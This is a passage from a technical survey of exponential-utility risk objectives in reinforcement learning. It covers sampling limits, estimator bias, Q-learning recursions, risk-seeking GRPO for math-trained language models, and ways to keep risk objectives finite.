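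A more general rule comes from importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution by reweighting samples from another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions the required number of samples is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence between the two distributions. Estimating $E[\exp(aL)]$ is a special case in which the target is the tilted distribution. For a standard normal loss the divergence is $a^2/2$ nats, so $a=10$ again requires about $\exp(50)$ samples.

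The rule also gives a quick check on training batches. A batch of 64 outcomes is large enough for a divergence of up to about $\ln 64 = 4.2$ nats, so for normal outcomes $a\sigma$ should be below about 2.9.

The count is only approximate, because the logarithm of the weight $\exp(aL)/E[\exp(aL)]$ varies under the tilted distribution. For the normal loss at $a=10$, this logarithm has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition. As the problem gets harder and the sample grows, the estimate's relative error goes to zero if and only if a typical weight under the target distribution (here, the tilted one), divided by the sample size, goes to zero. With $\exp(50)$ samples, about half of the tilted distribution has weights larger than the sample size. Consistent with this,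 the limit theorem for normal data shows that the sample average at the threshold converges to half of the true expectation. An agent that needs only the effective cost can tolerate this error, since a factor of two changes the cost by $\ln 2/10$, or 0.07.

### When error bars are valid

The usual error bar for a sample average comes from the variance of its terms. Here the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\exp(aL)) = E[\exp(2aL)] - E[\exp(aL)]^2,$$

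which involves the exponential expectation at $2a$. Rohwer and colleagues therefore find that ordinary error bars are valid only up to half of the largest usable $a$. For an exponential loss with mean 1, $a^*$ is 1. At $a=0.75$ the effective cost is 1.85 and the estimate converges to it, but the variance is infinite. A program would still print a standard error, because the variance of a finite sample is always finite.

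Between half the threshold and the threshold, Rohwer and colleagues recommend splitting the data into batches, estimating the value in each and using the spread of the estimates as an error bar. This error bar is more realistic, but smaller batches also reach less far into the tail. Above the threshold, the spread only confirms that the estimate is unreliable.

For a normal loss, the central limit theorem holds at every fixed $a$ as the sample grows, and *Operational risk modeled analytically II* (2015) reports the same for any tail that falls like $\exp(-cx^\rho)$ with $\rho>1$. The theorem fails if $a$ grows fast enough with the sample size. In practice, an agent with $a=10$ and a million samples is in this second case, because the sample is far too small for the theorem to be a useful approximation.

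### Why the estimate shows too little risk

Even below the threshold, the estimate is too low on average. The sample average of the exponentials is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave, so taking the logarithm of that average biases the estimate downward (Jensen's inequality). A risk-averse agent therefore underestimates its effective cost, and a risk-seeking agent underestimates its value.

Sadana and colleagues measured this underestimate for the gamma loss from the insurance example. They drew samples of 50, 100, 200 and 500 losses, 10,000 times for each size, and estimated the effective cost for $a$ between 0 and 2. The underestimate grew with $a$, and at $a=2$ it was still substantial with 500 losses.

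On average, only one loss in a sample of 500 exceeds 5.2, and about 37% of samples contain no loss that large. But at $a=2$, losses above 5.2 account for nearly a third of the true expectation, so a sample without them gives an effective cost of about 3.1 instead of 3.27. Fewer than 1% of samples contain a loss above 7, but adding a single loss of 7 to an otherwise accurate sample would raise the estimate to about 4.0. Most agents would therefore slightly underestimate the risk, and a few would greatly overestimate it.

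Resampling the observed losses (the ordinary bootstrap) doesn't remove the bias, because it never produces a loss larger than those in the data. Sadana and colleagues instead use a correction with four steps:

1. Fit a distribution to the observed losses.
2. Draw many samples of the original size from the fitted distribution, and estimate the effective cost from each.
3. Compare these estimates with the fitted distribution's exact effective cost, and take the median shortfall.
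4. Add this shortfall to the original estimate.

The fitted distribution is a mixture of normals, for which the effective cost has a simple formula. Fitting it by maximum likelihood, the standard method, still left the corrected estimate too low. Sadana and colleagues got better results by choosing the mixture that best reproduced the effective costs of small batches of the data. Another version, which matched the largest loss in each batch, tended to overestimate the risk.

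The bias can change a decision. In one of their examples, an agent with $a=3$ chooses between projects whose losses are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 times the same random quantity. With 10,000 observations, most standard methods lead the agent to choose the 0.8 project, while the corrected estimates lead it to choose the 0.4 project. Scaling up a loss has the same effect on the bias as raising $a$, so when the sample misses the tail, the riskiest project's risk is underestimated the most. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each observation against an estimate from the others, overestimates the risk on average, but in this example its estimate was below the true value in more than 75% of trials.

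The correction assumes that the loss has a tail no heavier than $\exp(-aCx)$ for some $C>2$, so $a$ must be less than half of $a^*$. For the gamma loss this limit is 2.08, which $a=2$ only just satisfies. At $a=2$ the variance of $\exp(aL)$ is finite but about 200 million times the squared mean. By the usual formula, a standard error of 10% of the mean would take 20 billion samples, although Chatterjee and Diaconis point out that such variance calculations often greatly overestimate the number of samples needed for good performance.

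The method also can't detect an infinite value. A mixture of finitely many normal distributions has a finite effective cost at every $a$, so the corrected estimate for a Pareto loss would be larger than the original but still finite.

### The policy gradient

Training usually requires the gradient of the value, the direction in which a small change to the policy improves it fastest. Suppose a policy with parameters $\theta$ produces a trajectory $\tau$, the full sequence of states and actions, with probability $p_\theta(\tau)$. Since $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta\nabla\ln p_\theta$, the gradient of the risk-seeking value is

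$$\nabla\,\frac1a\ln E[\exp(aX)] = \frac1a\cdot\frac{E[\exp(aX)\,S]}{E[\exp(aX)]},\qquad S=\nabla\ln p_\theta(\tau).$$

The vector $S$ is called the score. It is the sum of $\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$ over the actions in the trajectory, because the environment's own probabilities don't depend on $\theta$. Replacing both expectations with sample averages gives

$$\hat g = \frac1a\sum_{i=1}^M w_iS_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(aX_i)}{\sum_j\exp(aX_j)}.$$

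The estimated gradient is therefore a weighted average of scores, divided by $a$. A risk-averse agent uses weights proportional to $\exp(-aX)$ and a minus sign, so each update makes the worst trajectories less likely. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove essentially the same sample-size rule for these weighted averages as for plain averages, so a batch too small to estimate the value is generally also too small to estimate the gradient.

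When the largest term dominates the sum, it also has almost all the weight. In a sample of 10,000 Pareto losses, the largest is typically near 100 and the next near 71. At $a=1$, the weight of the second is $\exp(-29)$ times that of the first, less than one part in a trillion, so the agent learns almost entirely from one of its 10,000 trajectories.

If the exponential expectation is infinite, the formula for the true gradient generally becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined. The sample estimate of the gradient still looks normal because its weights add up to one. If the scores are bounded, the estimate is bounded too, however extreme the losses.

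Whether such a gradient is useful depends on where the extreme losses come from. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe option and a risky one with a Pareto loss. In a large enough sample, a trajectory in which the agent chose the risky option gets nearly all the weight. The update then correctly makes that option less likely, even though the objective is minus infinity at every positive probability of choosing it.

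Now suppose both options have independent losses with the same Pareto tail $1/x^2$, but 1 is added to every loss from the second. The agent picks each option half of the time and has $a=1$. Nearly all the weight goes to whichever option produced the largest loss. The second option does so in about 50.7% of batches of 10,000 trajectories, so almost half of the updates still favour it. In batches of a million, the figure is about 50.07%, because an extra loss of 1 matters less when the largest loss is near 1,000. Larger batches therefore make each gradient less informative, the reverse of what normally happens.

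### Diagnostics

A common check on the weights is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $M$ when all the weights are the same and 1 when one trajectory has all the weight. A low value is a clear sign that the estimate depends on very few observations, but a high value is much weaker evidence that the estimate is reliable. Suppose a loss is 100 with a probability of one in a billion and 0 otherwise. A sample of 10,000 losses will almost certainly contain only zeros, which gives the maximum effective sample size and an estimated cost of 0. At $a=1$ the true effective cost is 79.3. The effective sample size is a function of the sample variance of the exponentials, and Chatterjee and Diaconis consider that variance inherently unreliable as a test of convergence.

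Another check is to repeat the estimate on larger and larger parts of the data. If it keeps growing, the sample is too small for the chosen $a$, but the true value may still be finite, as for the normal loss at $a=10$. A stable estimate doesn't show that the true value is finite either. For the lognormal loss discussed earlier, the estimate at $a=0.01$ would look stable in any realistic sample, although the true value is infinite.

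Rohwer and colleagues offer a more informative test that doesn't require knowing the distribution. For a range of $a$, they compute the weighted average of the losses, $\sum_i w_iL_i$, which estimates the mean under the tilted distribution. They do this in many batches and plot the spread of the estimates across batches. The spread rises sharply towards the threshold and peaks around it, so repeating the test with larger batches shows how the threshold moves. With a normal tail, the threshold slowly increases as the batches grow, and with an exponential-rate tail it stays near $a^*$. With a heavy tail, there is no positive threshold.

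Debiossac, Kiesel and Lutz (2023), in *Convergence to the asymptotic large deviation limit*, applied the test to a laboratory experiment. They trapped a silica particle about 300 nanometres wide in laser light, pushed it with a delayed feedback force, and recorded the work done on it and the heat it exchanged. Work and heat had the same mean, but heat had broader tails because it also depends on the particle's energy at the start and end of each recording. At one feedback delay, the estimate for work converged at $a=6$ (in the experiment's units), while the estimate for heat failed beyond about 4.4. Over most of the range of delays, the measured limits for work matched the known theoretical ones. The experiment used 5 million trajectories per setting, far more than most agents could collect. The researchers also warn that the estimates can be computed at parameters where the true function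 does not exist.

A tail plot graphs the logarithm of the fraction of losses above $x$ against $x$. An exponential-rate tail gives a straight line with slope $-a^*$, a lighter tail bends downwards, and a heavy one flattens out. Plotting against $\ln x$ instead makes a power law straight. But the plot ends at the largest observation and its last few points are very noisy, so it would not help distinguish a Weibull loss with shape 0.99 from an exponential one.

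Resampling and deleting data can show how much a conclusion depends on the extremes. Toda and Walsh (2012), in *The Double Power Law in Consumption*, used both methods on US household consumption. They estimate that its tails follow power laws with an exponent of about 4, so moments of order above 4 or below $-4$ probably don't exist. In terms of log-consumption, these moments are exponential expectations with $a$ above 4. Economists had nevertheless computed sample moments of order 5 and $-10$ to test whether models of household risk aversion explain why stocks earn more than safe assets.

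When Toda and Walsh resampled the data and refitted such models, the unexplained part of the stock return clustered around two values, one of them zero. The fits near zero appeared perfect, but they tended to have a risk aversion above 4, where the population moments are unlikely to exist. This cluster disappeared when they removed the 100 highest and 100 lowest observations, less than 0.05% of the data. They found similar failures in data simulated from a model with power-law tails, even though the fitted model was correct. They conclude that researchers risk accepting a false model because sample moments always exist, even when the population moments don't. Removing extreme observations can't establish that a moment is infinite, though, since the estimate of a finite moment can depend just as heavily on a few observations.

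All these checks can miss an infinite value when measurements are limited. If a sensor cannot record losses above some level, or a simulator stops every task after 100 steps, the estimate converges to the value of the capped loss. Rohwer and colleagues argue that better instruments can always raise such a limit in principle, so a quantity should count as unbounded if its theoretical range is unbounded. But an agent trained in the capped simulator cannot get better measurements, and with enough data its estimate can pass every test even though the value for the uncapped task is infinite.

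## Learning algorithms with exponential objectives

Recent learning algorithms for exponential objectives avoid infinite values by limiting the rewards. Some are designed for discounted tasks with finitely many states and actions. Another gives a language model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In both cases, the value is finite at every risk parameter $a$, but the amount of data an agent needs can grow exponentially with $a$ times the range of possible returns.

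### A recursion for discounted tasks

Thoppe and colleagues and Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, use the same recursion for tasks that never end. Let $Q(s,u)$ be the value of taking action $u$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. For a risk-averse agent,

$$Q(s,u) = r(s,u) - \frac{\gamma}{a}\ln\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,u)\exp\left(-a\max_{u'}Q(s',u')\right).$$

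The agent takes the risk-averse value of the next state, discounts it and adds the current reward. It applies the same $a$ at every step, as in Hansen and Sargent's version for control, so at least one optimal policy does not change over time.

When chance enters after the first transition, this recursion generally gives a different value from applying exponential utility once to the total discounted reward. Suppose $\gamma=0.5$, the first two rewards are zero, and a coin flip then decides whether the third is 0 or −10. At $a=0.5$ the recursion gives −2.16, while exponential utility of the total gives −1.89 at the matching risk parameter, $a/\gamma=1$. Thoppe and colleagues state that the two agree for any fixed policy, but their proof uses Jensen's inequality in both directions, and only one is valid. The valid direction shows that, for a risk-averse agent, the recursion never gives a higher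 value than exponential utility of the total.

The algorithms therefore find the best policy for the recursive objective, which may not be the best fixed policy for the total. Mortensen and Talebi treat the two objectives as separate modelling choices. They note that the recursive one can discourage an agent at every step from entering dangerous states, which may be desirable or too conservative, depending on the application.

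### Q-learning

In ordinary Q-learning, an agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,u)$. After each transition it moves one estimate a little towards $r+\gamma\max_{u'}Q(s',u')$, and over many transitions these targets average out to the correct value.

This doesn't carry over directly, because the recursion takes a logarithm after averaging over next states. With a single observed next state, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving the ordinary target. An agent that averaged these targets would learn the risk-neutral value whatever the value of $a$.

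Thoppe and colleagues propose two solutions. The first adds a second table $g$, which tracks the average of the exponentials:

$$g(s,u) \leftarrow g(s,u) + b_n\left[\exp\left(-\tfrac{a}{\gamma}\left(r+\gamma\max_{u'}Q(s',u')\right)\right) - g(s,u)\right],$$

$$Q \leftarrow Q + c_n\left[-\tfrac{\gamma}{a}\ln g - Q\right].$$

The step sizes $b_n$ and $c_n$ both shrink over time, but $c_n$ shrinks faster, so $g$ has time to settle before $Q$ changes much.

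The second algorithm stores $x=\exp(-aQ/\gamma)$ instead of $Q$:

$$x(s,u) \leftarrow x(s,u) + b_n\left[\exp\left(-\tfrac{a}{\gamma}r\right)\left(\min_{u'}x(s',u')\right)^{\gamma} - x(s,u)\right].$$

This update does not take the logarithm of an average, so a single transition gives an unbiased target for the current table. The agent can recover $Q$ at the end.

Both algorithms converge to the solution of the recursion with probability one, provided the agent keeps visiting every state and action and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. For the first, Thoppe and colleagues also prove that the average error after $n$ updates can fall almost as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ if a simulator supplies independent samples. For the second, they prove a rate only for a simplified version with a single number in place of the table, because the slope of $x^\gamma$ grows without bound as $x$ approaches zero.

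The proofs rely on bounded rewards. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, every $Q$ stays between $-C$ and $C$, where $C=r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The table $g$ then stays between $\exp(-aC/\gamma)$ and $\exp(aC/\gamma)$. This limits the noise in each update and keeps $g$ away from zero, where a small error would cause a large error in its logarithm. However, the constant in the error bound includes a factor of $\exp(3aC/\gamma)$.

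An example from the paper shows how large this factor can be. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $a=0.1$, an agent chooses between a safe action with reward 0 and a risky one with reward 1. The risky action has a 1% chance of leading to a state with value −100, where the reward is −10 at every step forever. A risk-neutral agent values the risky action at 0.917 and the safe one at 0.826, so it chooses the risky action. Under the recursion, the risky action is worth −47.59 and the safe one 0.

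In this example $C=100$, so the factor is $\exp(33.3)$, or about $3\times10^{14}$. Since the error falls no faster than about $1/\sqrt n$, the bound gives no useful guarantee until $n$ is around $10^{29}$. Actual learning is probably much faster, but it still depends on seeing the bad state. An agent that tries the risky action 100 times has a 37% chance of never reaching that state. If it never does, and estimates the value from this data alone, it will conclude that the risky action is worth 10. The main text has no experiments showing how the algorithms perform in practice.

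### How the amount of data grows

Mortensen and Talebi measure more directly how much data a large $a$ requires. They assume that each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the discounted return lies between 0 and $R=1/(1-\gamma)$. A simulator lets the agent sample the next state from any state and action. The algorithm draws the same number of samples for each state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and applies the recursion repeatedly to the estimated model. Each repetition shrinks the remaining computational error by a factor of $\gamma$, so the main difficulty is collecting enough data.

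To see how $a$ affects the number of samples the agent needs, let $V$ be the value of the next state. The agent has to estimate $E[\exp(-aV)]$, which lies between $\exp(-aR)$ and 1. When this expectation is near its lower end, an error of $\tau$ in the estimate becomes an error of about $\tau\exp(aR)/a$ in the value. To keep the error in the value below $\varepsilon$, $\tau$ must be at most about $a\varepsilon\exp(-aR)$. Sampling error falls like one over the square root of the sample size, so the agent needs on the order of $\exp(2aR)/(a\varepsilon)^2$ samples for each state and action.

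Errors also accumulate over time. With $S$ states and $K$ actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the total number of samples that Mortensen and Talebi prove sufficient for learning the values is

$$\frac{SK\gamma^2}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\frac{e^{aR}-1}{a}\right)^2.$$

Their bound for learning a good policy has an additional factor, which is the smaller of $S$ and $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

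They also prove that, for small enough $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can guarantee success on every such task with fewer than a number of samples proportional to

$$\frac{SK\gamma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{e^{aR}-3}{a^2}.$$

The table shows how both bounds depend on $aR$ for a fixed discount factor. It gives the sufficient number of samples relative to its limit as $a$ goes to zero, and it leaves out an unknown constant from the necessary number.

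| $aR$ | Sufficient: $\left(\frac{e^{aR}-1}{aR}\right)^2$ | Necessary: $\frac{e^{aR}-3}{(aR)^2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | no bound |
| 5 | 870 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 4.9 million | 220 |
| 20 | $5.9\times10^{14}$ | 1.2 million |

The gap between the two bounds is very large, and Mortensen and Talebi leave open which is closer to the truth. Both bounds grow exponentially, whereas the number of samples a risk-neutral agent needs grows only like $R^3$.

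The exponential growth comes from rare bad outcomes. In the tasks that Mortensen and Talebi construct for the lower bound, each action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever or to one that gives 0 forever. If $R=10$, $a=1$, and the bad state has a probability of $\exp(-10)$, or about 1 in 22,000, the next state's risk-averse value is 9.31 instead of 10. To detect this difference, the agent needs tens of thousands of samples, because a smaller sample will usually miss the bad state.

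If the reward range is $w$ instead of 1, $a$ becomes $wa$ (the paper first prints $a/w$, but its derivation gives $wa$), so doubling every reward squares the exponential factor. As the range goes to infinity, so does the sufficient number of samples, and in the limit the guarantee doesn't apply to any finite amount of data.

Mortensen and Talebi tested the algorithm on RiverSwim, a standard task in which an agent moves left or right along a chain of states. Their version has eight states and a discount factor of 0.95. Moving left in the leftmost state earns a reward of 0.05, moving right in the rightmost state earns 1, and all other moves earn nothing. They used between 160 and 1,600 samples, repeated each test 1,000 times, and compared $a=0$, 1 and 1.25. Learning a near-optimal policy took more data at higher $a$, and even the step from 1 to 1.25 made a large difference. This fits the theory,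 but three values of $a$ on one task can't establish that the growth is exponential. With $R=20$, the agents at $a=1$ used far fewer samples than the worst-case formulas suggest, so this task is probably much easier than the hardest ones.

### Policy gradients for language models

Tables of values are impractical for language models, so developers use policy gradients instead. Thoppe and colleagues point out that policy-gradient methods are not guaranteed to reach the best fixed policy.

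Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use a risk-seeking objective to make models explore more. They train models on mathematics problems and reward each response based on whether its final answer is correct. Ordinary training with these rewards often raises pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct, but makes responses less varied. It can therefore lower pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct.

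For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with reward $r(y)$, the objective is

$$E_x\left[\frac1a\ln E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[\exp(a\,r(y))]\right].$$

The logarithm is inside the average over prompts, so the objective is risk-seeking over the responses to each prompt but risk-neutral across prompts. With rewards of 0 and 1, the value for each prompt is between 0 and 1, and it tends to 1 as $a$ grows if the model has any chance of answering correctly.

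The method, RS-GRPO, modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of $N$ responses to a prompt and gives each an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training makes the response more or less likely. The ordinary advantage is the reward minus the group's average (Jiang and colleagues leave out a further normalisation step from the original algorithm). RS-GRPO replaces it with

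$$A_i = \frac1a\left(\frac{\exp(a\,r_i)}{\frac1N\sum_j\exp(a\,r_j)}-1\right),$$

which tends to the ordinary advantage as $a$ goes to zero. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

The table gives the advantages of a correct and a wrong response in a group of 16.

| Correct responses | $a$ near 0 | $a=2$ | $a=4$ | $a=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 / −0.06 | 2.14 / −0.14 | 2.89 / −0.19 | 1.86 / −0.12 |
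| 8 | 0.50 / −0.50 | 0.38 / −0.38 | 0.24 / −0.24 | 0.12 / −0.12 |
| 15 | 0.06 / −0.94 | 0.03 / −0.43 | 0.02 / −0.25 | 0.01 / −0.12 |

A higher $a$ shifts training towards hard prompts. But a response's weight cannot exceed the total weight of its group, so its advantage cannot exceed $(N-1)/a$. Beyond some point, raising $a$ therefore reduces the advantage of even the only correct response in a group.

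Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time. The mean reward is 0.01, but at $a=8$ the risk-seeking value is

$$\frac18\ln(0.99+0.01e^8)\approx0.43.$$

A group of 16 responses contains no correct answer 85% of the time. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, however much weight the objective gives to a success. Jiang and colleagues discard these groups and those in which every answer is correct.

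Even when a group contains a success, it usually gives too low an estimate of how heavily the objective weights rare successes. The exact risk-seeking value rises at a rate of 12.1 per unit of success probability, compared with 1 for the mean reward. The average estimate from groups of 16, including those without a success, is 1.74. Training on this prompt is therefore much less risk-seeking than the formula suggests. Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule calls for a sample of about 75 responses, and a group would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of containing a success.

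### Why risk-seeking training can help

Jiang and colleagues prove that one step of ordinary policy-gradient training can lower the probability of the best action, while a risk-seeking step raises it if $a$ is large enough. Suppose a policy chooses between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 and probabilities of 1%, 50% and 49%. The policy uses the standard softmax form, in which each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its parameter. An ordinary step mostly strengthens the second action, because it is common and better than average. With a learning rate of 1, this step lowers the best action's probability from 1% to 0.998%, while a risk-seeking step with $a=8$ raises it to 1.059%.

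These steps use exact gradients, so the sampling problem above doesn't arise. Jiang and colleagues also prove that once $a$ is above some threshold, raising it further makes the improvement smaller.

The paper illustrates the effect with 100 actions that form two peaks, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. The policy starts near the lower peak. Ordinary training and training with low $a$ converged to a reward of 0.6, while training with $a$ of 4 or more reached 1.0.

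### Results on mathematics problems

The main experiments used five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of training problems. Jiang and colleagues tested the models on the 500 problems in MATH500, with 32 responses to each, and on five sets of 30 or 40 competition problems, with 1,024 responses to each. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32 over these six benchmarks, in percent, for five of the training runs.

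| Model and training set | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, deepmath103k | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, deepmath103k | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, dapo17k | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math12k | 4.9 / 28.7 | 23.7 / 41.8 | 24.8 / 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, math12k | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

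RS-GRPO raised pass@32 in all five runs, by 1.6 to 5.0 percentage points. Pass@1 rose in four runs and was practically unchanged in the other. The direction is consistent, but the results table doesn't show how much scores vary across repeated training runs, and a single problem changes the score by about three points on most of the benchmarks.

RS-GRPO's advantage over methods that optimise pass@$k$ directly is less clear. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on deepmath103k, a method by Mahdavi and colleagues had a higher pass@32 than RS-GRPO (51.0% vs 48.3%) but a lower pass@1 (26.2% vs 28.6%). Jiang and colleagues say RS-GRPO's pass@1 is better because it still learns from prompts that the model usually answers correctly, whereas several of the other methods ignore a prompt once its accuracy passes a threshold.

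Risk-seeking training also didn't always preserve the original model's abilities. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct had a pass@32 of 89.6% on MATH500 before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after RS-GRPO. For this model and Qwen2.5-7B, pass@$k$ after RS-GRPO stayed below the original model's at high $k$. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from the original one for training to reach.

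Jiang and colleagues compared $a=0$, 2, 4 and 8 on the two Qwen2.5-Math models. With a higher $a$, the models solved more of the training problems at least once, but their average reward rose more slowly. They recommend $a=2$, which improved pass@32 while raising pass@1 by one or two points on the larger model.

The larger model also gave more distinct final answers after RS-GRPO than after GRPO. Of the problems that it never solved after GRPO, it solved 8% some of the time after RS-GRPO, with accuracy of up to 40%, while only 3% moved the other way. However, after RS-GRPO it occasionally made mistakes on problems that it had always solved after GRPO.

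### Training for the worst responses

A developer worried about rare harmful responses needs a risk-averse objective instead. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use conditional value-at-risk over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of responses. Earlier risk-averse fine-tuning fixed $\alpha$ during training, so each level of caution needed its own model. Liu and colleagues train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so the user can change $\alpha$ without retraining.

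The reward is the reward model's score with the usual KL penalty. During training, the algorithm samples prompts and values of $\alpha$, and a second network learns the threshold that separates the worst fraction of responses from the rest. Liu and colleagues tried two ways of making the language model depend on $\alpha$, including $\alpha$ in the prompt and using $\alpha$ to mix several sets of parameter changes. The second method gave more reliable control.

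The experiments used two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. The single model performed about as well as models trained separately for each $\alpha$. At values of $\alpha$ not used in training, its worst responses were at least as good as those from the alternatives, which included prompting and combining the outputs of separately trained models.

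Conditional value-at-risk limits the weight of any response to $1/\alpha$, whereas exponential weights have no limit that holds for all rewards. But it still needs data, since with $\alpha=0.05$ a group of 16 responses has a 44% chance of containing none of the worst 5%. The learned threshold helps by sharing information across prompts, but it can't provide examples of failures that the model hasn't produced.

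### Rewards without a natural bound

None of the three studies of exponential objectives tests naturally unbounded rewards, such as profit or open-ended scores. Thoppe and colleagues assume finite tables of rewards, Mortensen and Talebi keep each reward between 0 and 1, and Jiang and colleagues score answers as right or wrong in their experiments. Their results therefore don't show how the algorithms behave when the exponential expectation is infinite.

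RS-GRPO would run unchanged on such rewards, since its formula accepts any number. If one response in a group of 16 earned a profit of a million and the others earned almost nothing, that response's advantage at $a=2$ would be 7.5. It would still be 7.5 if the profit were a billion. Here too, one could not tell from the size of the updates that the objective was infinite.

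## Ways to keep the objective finite

When the outcomes have no natural bound, a designer who wants a finite objective has to change the outcomes, the risk parameter, the objective or the penalty. We can compare most of these changes using one example, a Pareto loss $L$ with $P(L>x)=1/x^2$ for $x\geq1$. Its mean is 2, its variance is infinite, and its effective cost is infinite at every positive $a$.

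### Clipping the loss

The simplest change is to replace $L$ with $\min(L,c)$ for some clip level $c$. At $a=1$, the integral formula for the exponential expectation gives

$$E[\exp(\min(L,c))] = e + \int_1^c \frac{e^x}{x^2}\,dx.$$

For large $c$, almost all of the integral comes from $x$ close to $c$, where $1/x^2$ hardly changes. The integral is therefore about $e^c/c^2$, and the effective cost is about

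$$c - 2\ln c.$$

This is 42 when the loss is clipped at 50 and 488 when it is clipped at 500, while the mean of the clipped loss rises only from 1.98 to 1.998.

Raising the clip from 50 to 60 raises the effective cost of $L$ from 42 to 52, but the data will often not show this difference. A sample of 1,000 losses has a 67% chance of containing none above 50, and it then gives the same estimate under either clip. The choice of clip can also change what the agent does. If the agent is offered a sure loss of 45 instead of $L$, it refuses when the clip is 50 and accepts when it is 60.

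Clipping distorts the objective less when $a$ is small. Losses clipped at $c$ contribute about $e^{ac}/c^2$ to the expectation, which is below 1 when $ac < 2\ln c$. At $a=0.1$, a clip at 50 satisfies this condition and gives an effective cost of 2.90, while a clip at 500 violates it and gives 376.

Clipping also makes the agent indifferent between all losses of $c$ or more. With a clip at 50, the agent would choose a near-certain loss of a million over a sure loss of 50 if the first option gave it any chance of losing only 49. Every bounded utility function has some version of this problem.

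Whether clipping keeps the objective finite depends on what the designer clips. In the one-state task, each step's cost was at most 0.2, but the value was infinite for $a$ above 0.527, so clipping each step's cost would not have helped. Clipping the total cost works, but the agent then has to keep track of its accumulated cost, which exponential utility normally makes unnecessary. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart in fine-tuning. The bound must apply to each response's reward, not to the average.

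### Keeping $a$ below $a^*$

Lowering $a$ is the only remedy here that keeps exponential utility and doesn't change the outcomes. It can't help with the Pareto loss, where $a^*=0$, and for a tail that decays at an exponential rate, it relies on a value of $a^*$ that no finite sample can confirm.

The condition also has to hold for every policy the agent might reach, so checking only the initial policy is not enough. Sadana and colleagues make this explicit for optimisation from data by extending the tail condition from their bias correction to a single random variable that bounds the loss from every available decision.

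Suppose an agent with $a=0.5$ chooses a stake $s$. Each unit of stake pays a sure 5 and brings an exponentially distributed loss with mean 1. The risk-averse value is

$$5s + 2\ln(1-s/2),$$

which peaks at $s=1.6$ and is minus infinity from $s=2$ onwards. An agent that starts at $s=1$ is safely inside the limit. But a batch of 100 outcomes has a 51% chance of containing no loss above 5 per unit. Every observed outcome is then a net gain, so the estimated value keeps rising with the stake, and an update based on this batch pushes the agent towards the region where the true value is minus infinity.

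An algorithm can become numerically unstable while the objective is still finite, so instability is not a reliable sign that $a$ has reached $a^*$. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, controlled a simulated thermostat with two versions of the same algorithm. The version that added a constant to the costs to make them non-negative became unstable for $a$ above 4, while the other ran at $a=30$. Adding a constant cannot make a finite expectation infinite, so the instability came from the arithmetic.

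### Mean and variance

A designer could replace the exponential objective with its small-$a$ approximation, the mean plus $a/2$ times the variance of the loss. This is finite only if the loss has two finite moments, and the Pareto loss has only one. If the loss is also clipped, the approximation is far less sensitive to the clip level than the exponential objective is. At $a=1$, it gives 4.4 for a clip at 50 and 6.7 for a clip at 500.

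However, the mean-variance approximation penalizes unexpectedly good outcomes as well as bad ones. Suppose $L$ is a reward instead of a loss, so the agent always receives at least 1. Exponential utility with $a=1$ values this reward at 1.52, but its mean-variance value is minus infinity, so the agent would prefer a certain loss of a million. The problem also occurs when the variance is finite. At $a=0.1$, the approximation valued the coin flip for 0 or 100 at $-75$, so the agent would pay up to 75 to avoid a gamble in which it can't lose money.

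The two objectives can also favour different controllers. Smith and Chapman simulated a thermostat designed to keep a room between 20 and 21 °C for an hour, with 10 million runs for each setting. When the room started at 19.8 or 20 °C, raising $a$ lowered the variance of the total deviation but raised its mean, as the approximation suggests. When it started at 20.5 °C or above, this held only for a narrow range of small $a$, and the trade-off was too small to matter in practice. Above that range, raising $a$ increased both the mean and the variance.

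### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes needs only a finite mean. For the Pareto loss, the level that a fraction $\alpha$ of losses exceed is $1/\sqrt\alpha$, and the average loss beyond any level is twice that level. The result is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{2}{\sqrt\alpha},$$

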